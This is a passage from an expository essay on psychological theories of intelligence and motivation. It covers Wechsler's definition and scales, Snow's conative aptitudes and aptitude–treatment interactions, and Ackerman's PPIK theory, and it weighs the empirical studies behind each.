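Combining the tests into a single IQ further reduces the share of variance that *g* does not explain. For the four invented tests, the loadings add up to 3.0, so *g* contributes 3.0², or 9.0, to the variance of the total score. That variance is 10.7, which is 1 for each test plus twice the sum of the six correlations. *g* accounts for 84 per cent of it, compared with an average of 57.5 per cent in the separate tests. Wechsler wrote that when an examiner pools tests rich in *g*, the common factor accumulates while the specific factors tend to cancel out. To explain why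 adding different tests makes sense, he observed that two dogs, three cats and four elephants make nine animals, provided that we ignore what distinguishes a cat from an elephant. But if drive and interest lay in the specific factors, as he believed, his own scoring method removed much of their contribution, which he wanted to keep.

Another problem with the range of 50 to 70 per cent is that a set of ability tests can't by itself show how much of "intelligent behaviour" the tests explain. A share of variance is always a share of the variance in some measure, so showing this would require a separate measure of how intelligently people behave, and psychologists would first have to agree on one.

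### What the scales score

Wechsler's 1939 test asked people to define words, answer general knowledge questions, do mental arithmetic, repeat digits, arrange pictures into a story and copy patterns with coloured blocks. He took most of these tasks from older tests. People earned points for right answers and, in some tasks, for speed. Two people who copied a pattern correctly in the same time got the same points, even if one was fascinated and the other was bored.

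Martín Jorge finds it paradoxical that Wechsler widened the concept of intelligence and then measured it with tasks that other psychologists had devised for a narrower one. Cureton suspected that the test had come first and that Wechsler was trying "to insert a theoretical foundation under what is obviously an empirical structure". Martín Jorge contrasts the test with the Vineland Social Maturity Scale, which Edgar Doll published in 1935 to measure how well people adapt to society. The examiner usually asks someone who knows the person well what he or she habitually does, such as dressing without help or managing money. Doll's scale thus measures typical performance, which is much closer to "dealing effectively with his environment" than copying patterns is.

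Wechsler wrote that no existing test could measure all of intelligence, and he asked only that his own measure enough of it to be a fairly reliable index of the whole. He thought that tests captured a smaller part of an adult's intelligence than of a child's. When a person's score conflicted with their life history, he advised psychologists to trust the life history. He treated the IQ as one piece of evidence in a clinical judgement, so the test alone didn't have to cover everything in his definition of intelligence.

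But he also replied, more boldly, that scores already reflect non-intellective factors. Nobody can do a test without some interest and persistence, and other test designers had treated these as disturbances to remove. Wechsler thought this was a mistake, because the tests that best excluded such factors seemed to him worse measures of general intelligence. He wanted tests in which these factors were clearly present and an examiner could assess them objectively. He described his performance tests, which used pictures and blocks, as a beginning.

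Some later evidence supports the claim that scores reflect persistence. *Personality and intelligence*, a study of twins who took a later version of Wechsler's scale for children, found that persistence was related to test scores, whereas traits such as cooperativeness mostly were not. The relationships were weak, and most of the correlations between personality and ability fell below a published guideline for practical significance. The direction of influence is also uncertain, since children who find problems easy have more reason to persist with them. Experiments on test effort also suggest that effort has a small effect on scores among willing adults.

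A score can reflect something without measuring it. If you weigh yourself in a winter coat, the reading includes the coat's weight, but you can't work out from it how heavy the coat is. Similarly, a bright but bored person and a less able but determined one could both score 105, and nobody could tell from the total which was which. Joly made a similar complaint. Wechsler seemed to regard a test as measuring everything that influenced its scores, even when he did not know how large each influence was.

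Psychologists who use the narrower definition interpret the same facts differently. *The relations between personality, components of executive functions, and intelligence* describes a framework by Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic and Adrian Furnham that separates a person's actual ability from their test performance. In this framework, an anxious person may score lower without being less intelligent. In their since-retracted article, Duckworth and colleagues worried that the traits behind test effort make intelligence look like a better predictor of success than it is. Wechsler counted those traits as part of intelligence, so he would not have shared this worry.

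The scales therefore measure the rational part of Wechsler's definition fairly well, but the rest only indirectly. Later revisions have not changed this. According to *Accounting for Intraindividual Profiles*, the current scale for children mostly follows CHC theory, so it has moved closer to a classification of cognitive abilities than to his definition.

### From a kind of energy to an effect

Wechsler's view of intelligence broadened over time. In *Cognitive, conative, and non-intellective intelligence* (1950), he argued that intelligence was a manifestation of the whole personality and not the same as intellectual ability, however broadly defined. He counted drive, persistence, will and interest as influences on achievement even in learning, which psychologists had tended to explain by intellect alone.

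In 1939 Wechsler compared general intelligence to electricity, a kind of energy whose nature we don't know but which we recognise by its effects. Solving equations and building bridges were effects of intelligence, as heat and magnetism were effects of electricity. In the preface to the 1958 edition of his book, he reversed the comparison and described intelligence as itself an effect of the interaction of various abilities, including non-intellective ones. Pearson, which publishes his tests, still describes his view this way in its profile *David Wechsler, PhD*.

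Treating intelligence as an effect helps with the question of whether motivation is part of intelligence or a cause of it. Reasoning and persistence are then both among its causes, and there is no special reason to call either one intelligence, just as soil and rain both contribute to a harvest but neither is part of it. The drawback is that many other things also help people to act effectively, including sleep, good health and money. Wechsler counted only abilities of the person, which excludes money. Sleep and health are harder to exclude on principle, because a tired person thinks and acts less well.

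### Three senses of "purposefully"

Acting purposefully could mean having purposes at all, pursuing them effectively, or having good ones. Someone who spends every day on the sofa wanting nothing has no purposes, even if he could solve a puzzle quickly when given one. A student who enrols in statistics and gives up in the fifth week has a purpose but doesn't pursue it effectively. A swindler who plans for years and gets away with it pursues his purpose effectively, but the purpose is bad.

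Wechsler's early texts are mostly about pursuing purposes effectively. Persistence at a task, one of his favourite examples, is useful only with a purpose, though the purpose needn't be a good one. He also described intelligence as the ability to use one's mental energy in situations that have "content and purpose". This makes the purpose part of the situation the person has to deal with, as in an intelligence test, where the examiner supplies it. He covered having purposes mainly through drive, interest and the desire to succeed. He assumed that people want things, but said little about where their wants come from or how they choose between them.

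The capacity to avoid mischief reads more naturally as prudence than as a requirement to have good purposes, because the context is whether a person can live outside an institution without getting into trouble. A swindler careful enough to stay out of trouble would have this capacity.

Wechsler went further in *Intelligence defined and undefined* (1975), where he treated intelligence as an aspect of behaviour and connected it with how appropriate, effective and worthwhile people's actions are, including what they want to do. "Worthwhile" brings in the quality of the purpose. But he called the article "a relativistic appraisal", and in his account, whether behaviour counts as intelligent depends partly on what other people value. The swindler might then fail to count as intelligent because his neighbours disapprove of swindling, not because of any fault in how he thinks or how hard he works.

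## Snow's conative aptitudes

Richard Snow, an educational psychologist at Stanford who died in 1997, agreed with Wechsler that drive and persistence matter, but he classed them as aptitudes rather than as part of intelligence. He accepted that *g* reflects the ability to learn. Most research on aptitude concerned cognitive abilities such as verbal and spatial reasoning, but Snow used the word for any characteristic that prepares a person to succeed in a particular situation. As Kyllonen and Lajoie recall in *Reassessing Aptitude* (2003), he sometimes included attitudes and even physical characteristics.

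In Snow's sense, an aptitude is always an aptitude for something. According to *Conceptual Framework and Design of the High School Study* (Shavelson, Roeser and colleagues, 2002), he saw performance as a transaction between what people bring to a situation and what the situation helps or hinders them in doing. Suppose Ruth habitually pursues any question that interests her. This habit is an aptitude for a course that ends in a project of her own design. In a course with a packed syllabus and a test every Friday, the same habit uses up her revision time and becomes what Snow's circle called an inaptitude.

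Carroll's concept of ability concerns how hard a task someone can manage under favourable conditions, whereas Snow's concept of aptitude concerns how someone will do under the conditions they will actually meet. A teacher can therefore call persistence an aptitude for a statistics course without claiming that persistent students are more intelligent. Snow regarded intelligence as both the main raw material of education and its main product, according to the publisher's description of *Remaking the Concept of Aptitude*, a book that his collaborators Corno, Cronbach and colleagues finished after his death. When he catalogued motives and work habits, he avoided the words "intelligence" and "personality" because he found them too vague for the purpose.

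### From wish to action

That catalogue, Snow and Jackson's *Assessment of Conative Constructs for Educational Research and Evaluation* (1993), has 26 entries in five groups. A construct is a trait or state that researchers infer from behaviour or answers because they can't observe it directly. Snow and Jackson arranged the conative constructs along a path from wishes to wants, intentions and actions. They took this path from the German psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Julius Kuhl.

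Achievement orientation belongs near the start of the path because it affects which goals attract people. Early researchers studied the need for achievement, a desire to do things better or more efficiently, and distinguished hope of success from fear of failure. People who mainly hope for success tend to choose moderately difficult tasks, while those who mainly fear failure prefer tasks that are very easy or so hard that everyone expects them to fail. Later researchers asked whether students want to master a subject or to look good compared with their classmates.

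Interest, a fairly lasting attraction to a subject or activity, also belongs mostly on the motivational side. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can do what a particular task requires. It helps turn a want into an intention, since few people commit to something they expect to fail at. It also affects how long people persist once they have committed, so its place on the path is less definite.

Kuhl used the term "action control" for the ways people protect an intention from distractions and competing wishes after they have made a decision. He contrasted it with state orientation, in which intrusive thoughts keep people from doing what they intend. After a bad mark, a state-oriented student keeps brooding, while one with better action control goes back to studying.

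### Crossing the Rubicon

By leading his army across the river Rubicon, Julius Caesar committed himself to civil war. Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer used the crossing as a metaphor for the point at which a person stops weighing a goal and becomes committed to it. Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018), in *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action*, describe four phases:

1. Before deciding, people weigh how desirable and how feasible their various wishes are.
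2. After committing to one of them, they plan when, where and how to act.
3. They act, and try harder when they run into difficulties.
4. They compare the result with the goal, and then drop the goal, lower it or try again.

Motivation dominates when people choose a goal and when they evaluate the result. Volition dominates in between, during planning and action.

The model also explains why people often don't do what they are committed to doing. It multiplies the strength of each intention by how well the present situation suits it, and people act on the intention with the highest product. In an invented example, Ruth's commitment to her problem set is 8 out of 10 and her commitment to messaging her sister is 5. On a crowded train, which suits the two tasks at 0.3 and 0.9, the products are 2.4 and 4.5, so she messages her sister. In the library, which suits them at 0.9 and 0.5, the products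 are 7.2 and 2.5, so she does the problem set. A student who never gets round to her work may therefore want to do it as much as other students do, but have made no plan to be somewhere suitable.

In *Thought Contents and Cognitive Functioning in Motivational versus Volitional States of Mind*, Heckhausen and Gollwitzer (1987) tested whether people think differently before and after a decision. They told 82 female university students that they would make up a story from a set of pictures as a test of creativity. Half the women could choose between colour and black-and-white pictures, and the experimenter assigned the others a set. The experimenter interrupted the women before or after the choice or assignment and asked what they had been thinking.

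Women who had yet to choose reported an average of 3.34 thoughts about the merits of the options or how to decide, compared with 0.79 for those who had just chosen. Women without a choice reported about one such thought at either point, so having a decision to make produced the deliberation.

The instructions probably exaggerated this difference, because the experimenter had told the women with a choice to take their time and ponder it. This is harder to argue for a second experiment, in which people remembered longer lists of words before deciding than after. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer took this as a sign that undecided people are more open to new information. In a further study, being undecided did not improve performance at arithmetic, so undecided people were not better at mental tasks in general.

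Choosing between two sets of pictures takes minutes and has few consequences. But Ruth may reconsider the whole course every Sunday evening for a term, moving back and forth between choosing a goal and pursuing it. Lyn Corno, one of Snow's closest collaborators, acknowledges in the encyclopedia article *Individual Differences* that theorists still dispute whether motivation and volition need to be separate concepts.

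### Matching teaching to students

If aptitudes depend on the situation, the best way to teach should differ between students. Snow and Lee Cronbach, who had earlier distinguished maximal from typical performance, spent years looking for such differences. They called them aptitude–treatment interactions, meaning that the effect of a teaching method (the "treatment") depends on a characteristic of the student.

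Suppose a college teaches statistics in two ways. In the structured class the lecturer sets out every step, and in the open class students work out methods for themselves. Each student has an anxiety score, *A*, from 0 to 10. The college plots exam marks against anxiety and fits a regression line, which gives the expected mark at each level of anxiety, for each class:

- Structured class: expected mark = 62 + *A*
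- Open class: expected mark = 82 − 4*A*

In the structured class, anxious students do slightly better, perhaps because they prepare more carefully. In the open class each extra point of anxiety costs four marks. The lines cross where 62 + *A* = 82 − 4*A*, which is at an anxiety score of 4. If half the students score 1 for anxiety and half score 7, these are the expected marks:

| | Structured class | Open class |
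|---|---|---|
| Calm students (*A* = 1) | 63 | 78 |
| Anxious students (*A* = 7) | 69 | 54 |
| Average | 66 | 66 |

If a college put the calm students in the open class and the anxious ones in the structured class, the average would rise to 73.5, because anxiety is an aptitude in the structured class and an inaptitude in the open one. A college that compared only the averages would miss this and conclude that the method makes no difference.

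The college has a reason to sort its students only if the lines cross within the range of the scale. If every mark in the open class were 21 points lower, the slopes would differ just as much, but the lines would no longer cross within that range. The structured class would then be better for everyone, although it would help anxious students most.

Real studies had to deal with several traits at once. Snow's doctoral students Ann Porteus and Penelope Peterson found that ability and anxiety together affected how useful students found instructional support, as Kyllonen and Lajoie describe. In other words, knowing that a student was anxious was not enough to predict how much the support would help, because its effect also depended on the student's ability. Snow called such a combination an aptitude complex. (Phillip Ackerman's later "trait complexes" are different. They are groups of traits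 that tend to occur together, whether or not they interact.)

Wijnen and Snow (1975) followed first-year medical students in the Netherlands as their situation changed. Their new course had them discuss medical cases in small groups without a teacher. Corno describes the study in a chapter she wrote on Snow's behalf for Collis and Messick's *Intelligence and Personality* (2001). In the first month, students of middling ability who valued learning with others did particularly well, while abler students who preferred to work independently tended to do badly. By the end of the fifth monthly block, the independent students were at the top of the class. Corno concludes that inaptitudes had become aptitudes.

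A simpler explanation for part of this is that the material had become more technical by then, so high ability may have counted for more. Wijnen and Snow also divided the students into groups by looking at the pattern of results, and only then searched the personality scales for traits that distinguished the groups. Such a search often turns up something by chance, so the finding needed to be repeated with new students.

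### Why interactions are hard to confirm

Cronbach and Snow reviewed the field in a 1977 handbook. They found that less able students tend to benefit from teaching that gives them a lot of help, while more able students tend to benefit from teaching that leaves more to them. But they admitted that even this result was not consistent from study to study.

One reason is that interactions are harder to detect than average effects. Suppose a researcher divides 100 students into four equal groups, one of calm students and one of anxious students under each teaching method. If marks within each group have a standard deviation of 15, the estimated average difference between the methods has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 3 marks. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice as large, at 6 marks. If structured teaching raised anxious students'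 marks by 5 and lowered calm students' marks by 5, the interaction would be 10 marks. In a study of this size, it would fail to reach statistical significance about six times in ten.

Cronbach came to see a deeper problem, which was that an interaction between anxiety and teaching method might itself depend on ability, and that dependence might vary with the subject or the teacher. Ten traits can combine with teaching method in ten ways singly, 45 in pairs and 120 in threes. In 1975 he compared the situation to a hall of mirrors and despaired of checking all the possibilities.

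Snow was more hopeful. He thought that labels such as "verbal ability" and "the spatial treatment" were too coarse, and that researchers should first work out the mental steps that a test and a lesson each require. He started a research programme to do this. The approach is a reasonable answer to the inconsistent results, but it only identifies where reliable interactions might be found.

Valerie Shute, who carried on this work, blamed the noisy conditions of early classroom studies and expected computers to give cleaner results. In one of her experiments, a program taught people about electricity by either telling them the rules or having them discover the rules from examples. People who spent more of their time exploring definitions and simulated circuits learned more in the discovery group but less in the group that was told the rules. Exploring is close to what Snow meant by a conative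 characteristic, but Shute measured it during the lesson, so it could partly reflect how the lesson was going. A college also couldn't use this measure to assign students to classes in advance.

Corno and other collaborators of Snow's wrote that research on whether affective and conative traits cause and predict success had produced "only … scattered (but suggestive) conclusions".

### The test in high-school science

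After Snow's death, his students and colleagues at Stanford tested a more modest part of his programme, the claim that motivation predicts achievement beyond what ability predicts. Lau, Roeser and Kupermintz (2002), in *On Cognitive Abilities and Motivational Processes in Students’ Science Engagement and Achievement*, studied 491 science students at one high school in northern California.

In the first semester, the students took four short tests of mathematical, verbal, spatial and fluid ability, which the researchers combined into one score for general ability. They also filled in a questionnaire about how confident they were in science and how interesting, useful and important they found it. In the second semester, they took a science test of 30 multiple-choice questions and, immediately afterwards, rated their mood, energy and effort during the test. The researchers also collected science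 grades and asked the students how much attention they paid in class, how much homework they did, and whether they planned to study science at college or work in it.

The analysis used 286 students and added the predictors in stages. Background came first, then ability, then motivation, so motivation got credit only for what the others had not already explained. The table shows the percentage of variance that each stage added. (The columns don't quite add up because of rounding.)

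| Predictors, in order | Science test | Science grade | Plans to continue in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, race and parents' education | 29 | 20 | 5 |
| General ability | 24 | 15 | 1 |
| Motivation and engagement | 9 | 12 | 32 |
| Total | 62 | 48 | 39 |

Ability mattered most for test scores, and motivation improved the prediction of grades slightly more than that of test scores. Webb and Alexander had found the same pattern decades earlier. Motivation mattered far more for students' plans, which ability hardly predicted.

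The results also fit Snow's view that the situation matters. How much students took part in class predicted their grades but not their test scores, and how engaged they felt during the test predicted their test scores but not their grades.

Ability and motivation were fairly separate. Abler students were more confident in science, but they did not value it significantly more once the researchers controlled for background. Lau and colleagues took this as support for Snow's idea that success has a performance pathway and a commitment pathway, linked mainly by students' beliefs about their own competence. This separation is also a reason to keep conation out of the definition of ability, as Snow did.

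The 9 and 12 per cent are probably too high as estimates of what motivation contributes. The ability score was only moderately reliable (0.67), so it missed some differences in ability. Students often know from past results how good they are at science, so their confidence may have predicted their scores partly by reflecting ability and knowledge that the short tests missed. The last stage also included homework and attention in class, which are behaviour rather than motives, and teachers partly base grades on them. However, Lau and colleagues point out that motivation would have explained more if they had entered it first, because any variance it shared with ability was attributed to ability.

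The study did not compare teaching methods, so it provides no evidence on aptitude–treatment interactions. In a related part of the project, the researchers sorted the science questions into three kinds of reasoning, hoping to show that different students do well on each. *On science achievement from the perspective of different types of tests* (Ayala, Yin and colleagues, 2002) reported that scores on questions of the same kind did not group together as expected. The sorting was unreliable because how students solved a problem seemed to depend on what they already knew as well as on the problem, much as Snow would have predicted.

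### Too many names, and too many questionnaires

Researchers have proposed conative constructs faster than they have tested whether those constructs differ. In the California study, seven separately named measures reduced to two factors. Students who found science interesting mostly also found it useful and important, and scores on three confidence scales correlated with one another. The two factors correlated at 0.44.

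Psychologists also make the opposite mistake of using one name for different things. They measure the need for achievement either with questionnaires or by asking people to make up stories about ambiguous pictures and counting the achievement themes. Snow and Jackson cite Spangler's (1992) review of 105 articles, in which the two kinds of measure correlated at only 0.088, so each accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variance in the other. Yet both were related to people's achievements, which suggests that they measure two different motives.

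Snow was among the first to complain about this. In their catalogue, Snow and Jackson criticise the field for small, isolated studies and hastily written questionnaires. They compiled the catalogue to get researchers to test the constructs against one another, and they describe their own arrangement of the constructs as provisional. Snow's circle therefore did not ignore the problem, but a list of 26 constructs is far from a tested structure like the one Carroll found for abilities.

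Other critics rejected the idea of motivational traits altogether, because someone who strives in one situation may not bother in another. Snow replied in a 1992 letter, which Corno's chapter reproduces, that a trait can matter in some situations and have no influence in others where circumstances are too strong. Nobody expects test anxiety, for example, to affect people on holiday. The reply works as long as researchers say beforehand which situations bring a trait out. Otherwise they could explain away any failed prediction by blaming the situation.

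Most of the evidence is also self-reported. Students who like to think of themselves as future scientists may report both that they value science and that they plan to study it, which would help explain the 32 per cent in the California study. The ratings of energy and effort after the science test may partly reflect how well the test went, as in Timothy Bates's experiments.

Some researchers have avoided questionnaires. Kuhl and his colleagues developed measures of action control based on how people perform at a task. Warren Willingham (1985) scored what he called productive follow-through from students' records of extracurricular activities in high school. Together with the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a standard admissions test, the scores predicted college grades better than the test alone. Activity records show what students did over several years, so they are better evidence of persistence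 than questionnaire answers. But they also reflect which activities schools offered and which students had to work after class.

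## Ackerman's theory of how interests and personality turn reasoning into knowledge

Snow asked how well people's traits suit a particular course. Phillip Ackerman, a psychologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to explain what people know by middle age, after decades of choosing what to read, study and work at. He started from Raymond Cattell's investment hypothesis, which connects fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) with crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill).

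Cattell proposed that people use their fluid ability to learn, and that those with more of it learn more from the same lessons. Someone's knowledge therefore depends partly on their past reasoning, which would explain why people who reason well also tend to know a lot. The hypothesis also fits how the two abilities change with age. Fluid ability rises until early adulthood, levels off and later declines. Crystallized ability can keep growing well into adulthood, because someone who reasons more slowly at 50 than at 25 still remembers much of what they learned in between.

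Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) explain in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* that Cattell thought knowledge depends on interest, memory and time spent learning, as well as on reasoning. He combined these additional factors into one quantity, the "common learning investment". McGrew adds that Cattell expected personality to play a part. But a single quantity can't explain why one person ends up knowing about opera and another about diesel engines. To explain that, Cattell needed an account of which interests and traits direct the investment, and into which subjects.

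### The four parts of PPIK

Ackerman proposed his theory in 1996 and called it PPIK, for intelligence-as-process, personality, interests and intelligence-as-knowledge. Intelligence-as-process is close to fluid ability. Intelligence-as-knowledge is everything a person has learned, so it is broader than the crystallized intelligence that most tests measure, which is largely vocabulary and general knowledge.

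Personality and interests affect how people turn reasoning into knowledge. Interests mainly affect which subjects people learn about, while personality matters more for how much they invest in learning overall. Hogan (2012) describes Ackerman's view that the intensity of this investment depends on typical intellectual engagement, a trait that is roughly how much someone likes using their mind.

Suppose Nadia and Daniel are both 18 and do equally well on reasoning tests. Nadia enjoys history more than machines, so she spends six hours a week learning about history and one learning about machines. Daniel has the opposite preference and does the reverse. By 50, each has spent about 10,000 hours on their favourite subject and about 1,700 on the other. Their jobs probably widen the gap, since Nadia is more likely to become a history teacher and Daniel a mechanic.

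At 50, Nadia and Daniel still do equally well on reasoning tests, though both solve fewer puzzles than they did at 18. Nadia knows far more than Daniel about the French Revolution, and he knows far more than she does about gearboxes. Nadia would probably score higher on an ordinary test of crystallized intelligence, because it has more questions about history than about gearboxes. Their friend Sam reasons as well as they do but dislikes mental effort, and has spent only an hour a week on each subject. He knows no more about history than Daniel and no more about machines than Nadia.

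This example leaves open how reasoning and investment combine. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* distinguishes two possibilities, both of which Cattell considered. If their effects add, an extra hour of reading teaches a weaker reasoner as much as it teaches Nadia. If their effects multiply, Nadia gains more from each hour, and her reasoning ability produces no knowledge of history unless she reads about it.

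Ackerman also complained that adult intelligence tests were modeled on tests for children. Binet and Simon had distinguished a psychological method, which tests memory and reasoning, from a pedagogical method, which tests what a child knows. They chose the psychological method because they wanted to predict success at primary school independently of a child's home background. Ackerman (1996) recounts in *Adult Intelligence* that later psychologists mostly made tests for adults by adding harder questions of the same kind. But adults rarely face completely new problems at work. A physicist and a carpenter each rely on what they have learned, and Ackerman wanted tests to give both of them credit for it.

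Ackerman cited a 1974 review by Warren Willingham, which suggested that tests of knowledge in a student's own subject predicted success in graduate school at least as well as general aptitude tests did. This supports testing what adults know, but it doesn't settle whether to call that knowledge intelligence. Someone could agree that Daniel's knowledge of gearboxes makes him a better mechanic and still say that he is exactly as intelligent as Sam.

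### Typical intellectual engagement

In 1992, Maynard Goff and Ackerman introduced typical intellectual engagement, which they defined as a person's "aversion or attraction to tasks that are intellectually taxing". The word "typical" refers to Cronbach's distinction between what people usually do and the best they can do. Goff and Ackerman measured the trait with a questionnaire of 59 statements, such as "I read a great deal" and "There are few topics that bore me".

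If engagement leads people to invest their reasoning ability in learning, it should be more closely related to knowledge than to reasoning. The meta-analysis *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* found that engagement correlated 0.35 with crystallized intelligence (knowledge) but only 0.12 with fluid intelligence (reasoning). These estimates come from only 13 and 11 results respectively, but the difference between them is large.

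The meta-analysis also offers an explanation linking this result to the experiments on test effort. Trying harder can help someone solve a puzzle, but it won't help much with the date of a treaty they have never read about. Most of the effort that matters for a knowledge test took place years earlier, so scores on it depend heavily on past typical performance, even though it is a test of maximal performance.

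Thomas Rocklin objected in 1994 that engagement was just another name for openness to experience, the "Big Five" personality trait that covers curiosity, imagination and love of art. He argued that the two were related to other measures in much the same way. Ackerman and Goff replied that the traits overlap but are not the same. One reason to think so is that openness includes both a part concerned with beauty and a more intellectual part, and engagement is closer to the intellectual one. *The Enriching Interplay between Openness and Interest* reports that the part concerned with beauty accounts for most of openness's link with artistic interests, while the more intellectual part is related to scientific interests.

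Data from a recent study by Ackerman and Ruth Kanfer partly support Rocklin. Among American high school students, later knowledge correlated 0.31 with engagement and 0.27 with openness. But the openness questionnaire was less reliable (0.64) than the short engagement scale (0.79). Dividing each correlation by the square root of its scale's reliability corrects for this and gives 0.35 for engagement and 0.34 for openness, so the two traits predicted knowledge about equally well. Engagement was more closely related to school grades than openness was, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.11 after the same correction.

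Engagement is even harder to distinguish from need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. *Integrating personality and intelligence* found that questionnaires for the two correlated almost as highly as their reliabilities allow. For example, random error limits the expected correlation between scales with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.89 to √(0.79 × 0.89), or 0.84, even if they measure exactly the same trait. This is the surplus of names that Snow complained about. The overlap doesn't refute the theory, because PPIK requires only that some such trait exists.

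A more serious problem is that "I read a great deal" nearly describes investment itself, so a correlation between agreeing with such statements and knowledge may show little more than that people who read a lot know a lot. People who know a lot may also agree partly because they notice how much they know.

### Traits that go together

In 1997 Ackerman and Eric Heggestad reviewed research on abilities, interests and personality and identified four trait complexes, which are groups of these traits that tend to occur together. They classified interests by John Holland's six types: realistic (tools and machines), investigative (science), artistic, social (helping or teaching people), enterprising (leading or persuading people) and conventional (orderly office work).

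| Trait complex | Abilities | Interests | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science/maths | Mathematical and spatial reasoning | Realistic, investigative | – |
| Intellectual/cultural | Verbal ability and knowledge | Artistic, investigative | Openness, typical intellectual engagement |
| Clerical/conventional | Speed at simple perceptual tasks | Conventional | Conscientiousness, respect for tradition |
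| Social | – | Social, enterprising | Extraversion |

Nadia's traits mostly belong to the intellectual/cultural complex and Daniel's to the science/maths one. Ackerman expected these two complexes to draw people towards academic learning, and the other two to draw them away from it. The social complex includes no abilities. This may be because sociable people don't tend to share any particular ability, but it may also be because few of the tests available in 1997 measured skill at dealing with others.

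The traits within a complex are often only modestly correlated. *The Enriching Interplay* cites a meta-analysis in which openness correlated 0.42 with artistic interests and 0.25 with investigative ones, so many people who are open to experience are not especially interested in science. The complexes also describe only which traits go together. Liking mathematics and being good at it would fall in the same complex whichever one led to the other.

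### What adults know

To test the theory, Ackerman needed to measure knowledge of far more subjects than intelligence tests cover. Eric Rolfhus and Ackerman (1999) gave undergraduates tests in 20 subjects. Students who knew a lot about one subject tended to know a lot about the others, and a general knowledge factor accounted for about half the variance in scores. The other half could include differences such as the one between Nadia and Daniel. Students high in openness and engagement knew more, and students tended to know more about subjects that matched their interests.

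Ackerman (2000), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge as the "Dark Matter" of Adult Intelligence*, then tested 228 educated adults aged 21 to 62 and found that the middle-aged knew more than the younger ones in many subjects. APS's *Intelligence Redefined*, a report of a talk by Ackerman, contrasts this finding with the traditional view that intelligence peaks at around 25. The paper's title compares such knowledge to the unseen matter thought to make up much of the universe, because intelligence tests mostly fail to detect it.

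Margaret Beier and Ackerman found something similar in 2001 when they tested adults on current events, which people mostly learn about outside school. Older adults knew more than younger ones, and crystallized intelligence predicted their knowledge better than fluid intelligence did. Openness and interests were also related to how much people knew. In 2003 they extended the approach to health knowledge.

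These studies compared people of different ages at one time. A 60-year-old and a 25-year-old in 2000 had gone to different schools and grown up with different newspapers and television, so some of the difference in their knowledge may come from when they were born. Ackerman's sample was also educated, and adults who left school early may have added less to their knowledge. The age differences fit the idea that people keep investing through adulthood, but many other theories would also predict that older people know more. PPIK's more distinctive claim is that interests and engagement help determine who learns what.

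### Following students over time

In *Investment and intellect*, von Stumm and Ackerman (2013) identified 34 traits that psychologists had described as affecting when, where and how people invest effort in their intellect. *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits* reports that their meta-analysis found an average correlation of about 0.30 between such traits and cognitive ability. Personality traits in general correlate less strongly with ability. But curiosity and knowledge measured at the same time could be correlated for several reasons, so researchers have increasingly measured curiosity first and knowledge later.

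Ackerman and Kanfer (2025), in *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement*, tested 910 students near Atlanta at the start of high school, when most were about 14. The students took nine reasoning tests and filled in questionnaires about their personality, interests, confidence and motivation. At the end of high school, 254 of them took tests of vocabulary, mathematics and six other school subjects. The researchers also obtained school records for 738 students. The table shows the additional percentage of variance that each group of traits explained when the researchers entered the groups in order.

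| Traits, in order | Knowledge of six subjects | Mathematics test | Number of advanced courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 49.7 | 16.1 | 36.6 |
| Personality, including engagement | 6.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Interests | 1.0 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| Self-rated ability | 4.3 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Motivational traits | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 62.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |

Ability at 14 was by far the strongest predictor of knowledge. The six interest scales added only about 1 per cent, which chance could explain, since six sets of random numbers would be expected to add about as much in a sample of this size. This seems to count against a theory in which interests guide learning.

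However, the knowledge score combined history, government, literature, biology, chemistry and Western civilisation. A student who preferred chemistry to literature would gain marks on one test and lose them on the other, so Nadia and Daniel might get the same total. The combined score therefore hides much of the effect that PPIK predicts. On the mathematics test, which covered a single subject, interests added 11.6 per cent, mainly because students who liked science or practical work did better. A fairer way to test the theory would be to predict the score in each subject from interest in that subject.

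The number of advanced courses a student takes measures investment directly. Students who took at least one Advanced Placement course, which is optional and college-level, had scored an average of 0.55 standard deviations higher in engagement and 1.11 higher in general ability than students who took none. Ackerman and Kanfer concluded that traits such as engagement matter more when students can choose what to study.

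Their participants were volunteers with good grades, and most did not take the final tests. The researchers also didn't test knowledge of the six subjects at the start, so engaged students may already have known more. Engagement still correlated 0.25 with final knowledge after the researchers controlled for first-year grades, but grades only roughly measure what a 14-year-old knows.

Other studies measured knowledge at the start and end and tried to predict the change. Scherrer and colleagues found eight that had followed fluid ability, knowledge and at least one investment trait in young people, seven in Germany and one in China. Most found that the traits did not predict how much knowledge grew. The largest, by Clemens Lechner and colleagues, followed 4,646 German pupils up to the ninth grade. Pupils' interest in reading or mathematics predicted their progress in that subject, but general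 openness did not predict progress in either. Interest also helped abler pupils more, which fits the idea that reasoning and investment multiply each other's effects. In the Chinese study, too, interest predicted later exam scores in English and mathematics. Investment seems easier to detect when researchers measure interest in the same subject as the knowledge they test.

In their own study, Scherrer and colleagues tested 341 pupils at academically selective German schools twice, about ten months apart. Neither fluid ability nor need for cognition significantly predicted gains in knowledge, and there was no sign that either strengthened the other's effect. But after correction for unreliability, knowledge scores at the two times correlated at 0.92, so the first score accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the second and left only 15 per cent for anything else to explain. The estimated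 effect of need for cognition was positive and moderate (0.24), but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One inconclusive result over a school year doesn't refute a theory about decades of adult life, but together with the other weak results it is evidence against large effects in childhood.

The latest evidence comes from younger children. Koerber and Osterhaus (2026), in *Faces and phases of epistemic curiosity in science learning*, followed 122 German children from kindergarten to the fourth grade. Parents rated how much their children enjoyed learning new things and how much it bothered them not to understand something. Enjoyment of learning predicted science knowledge at the end of primary school after controlling for intelligence and science knowledge in kindergarten. Enjoyment correlated 0.34 with knowledge in the third grade and 0.28 in the fourth.

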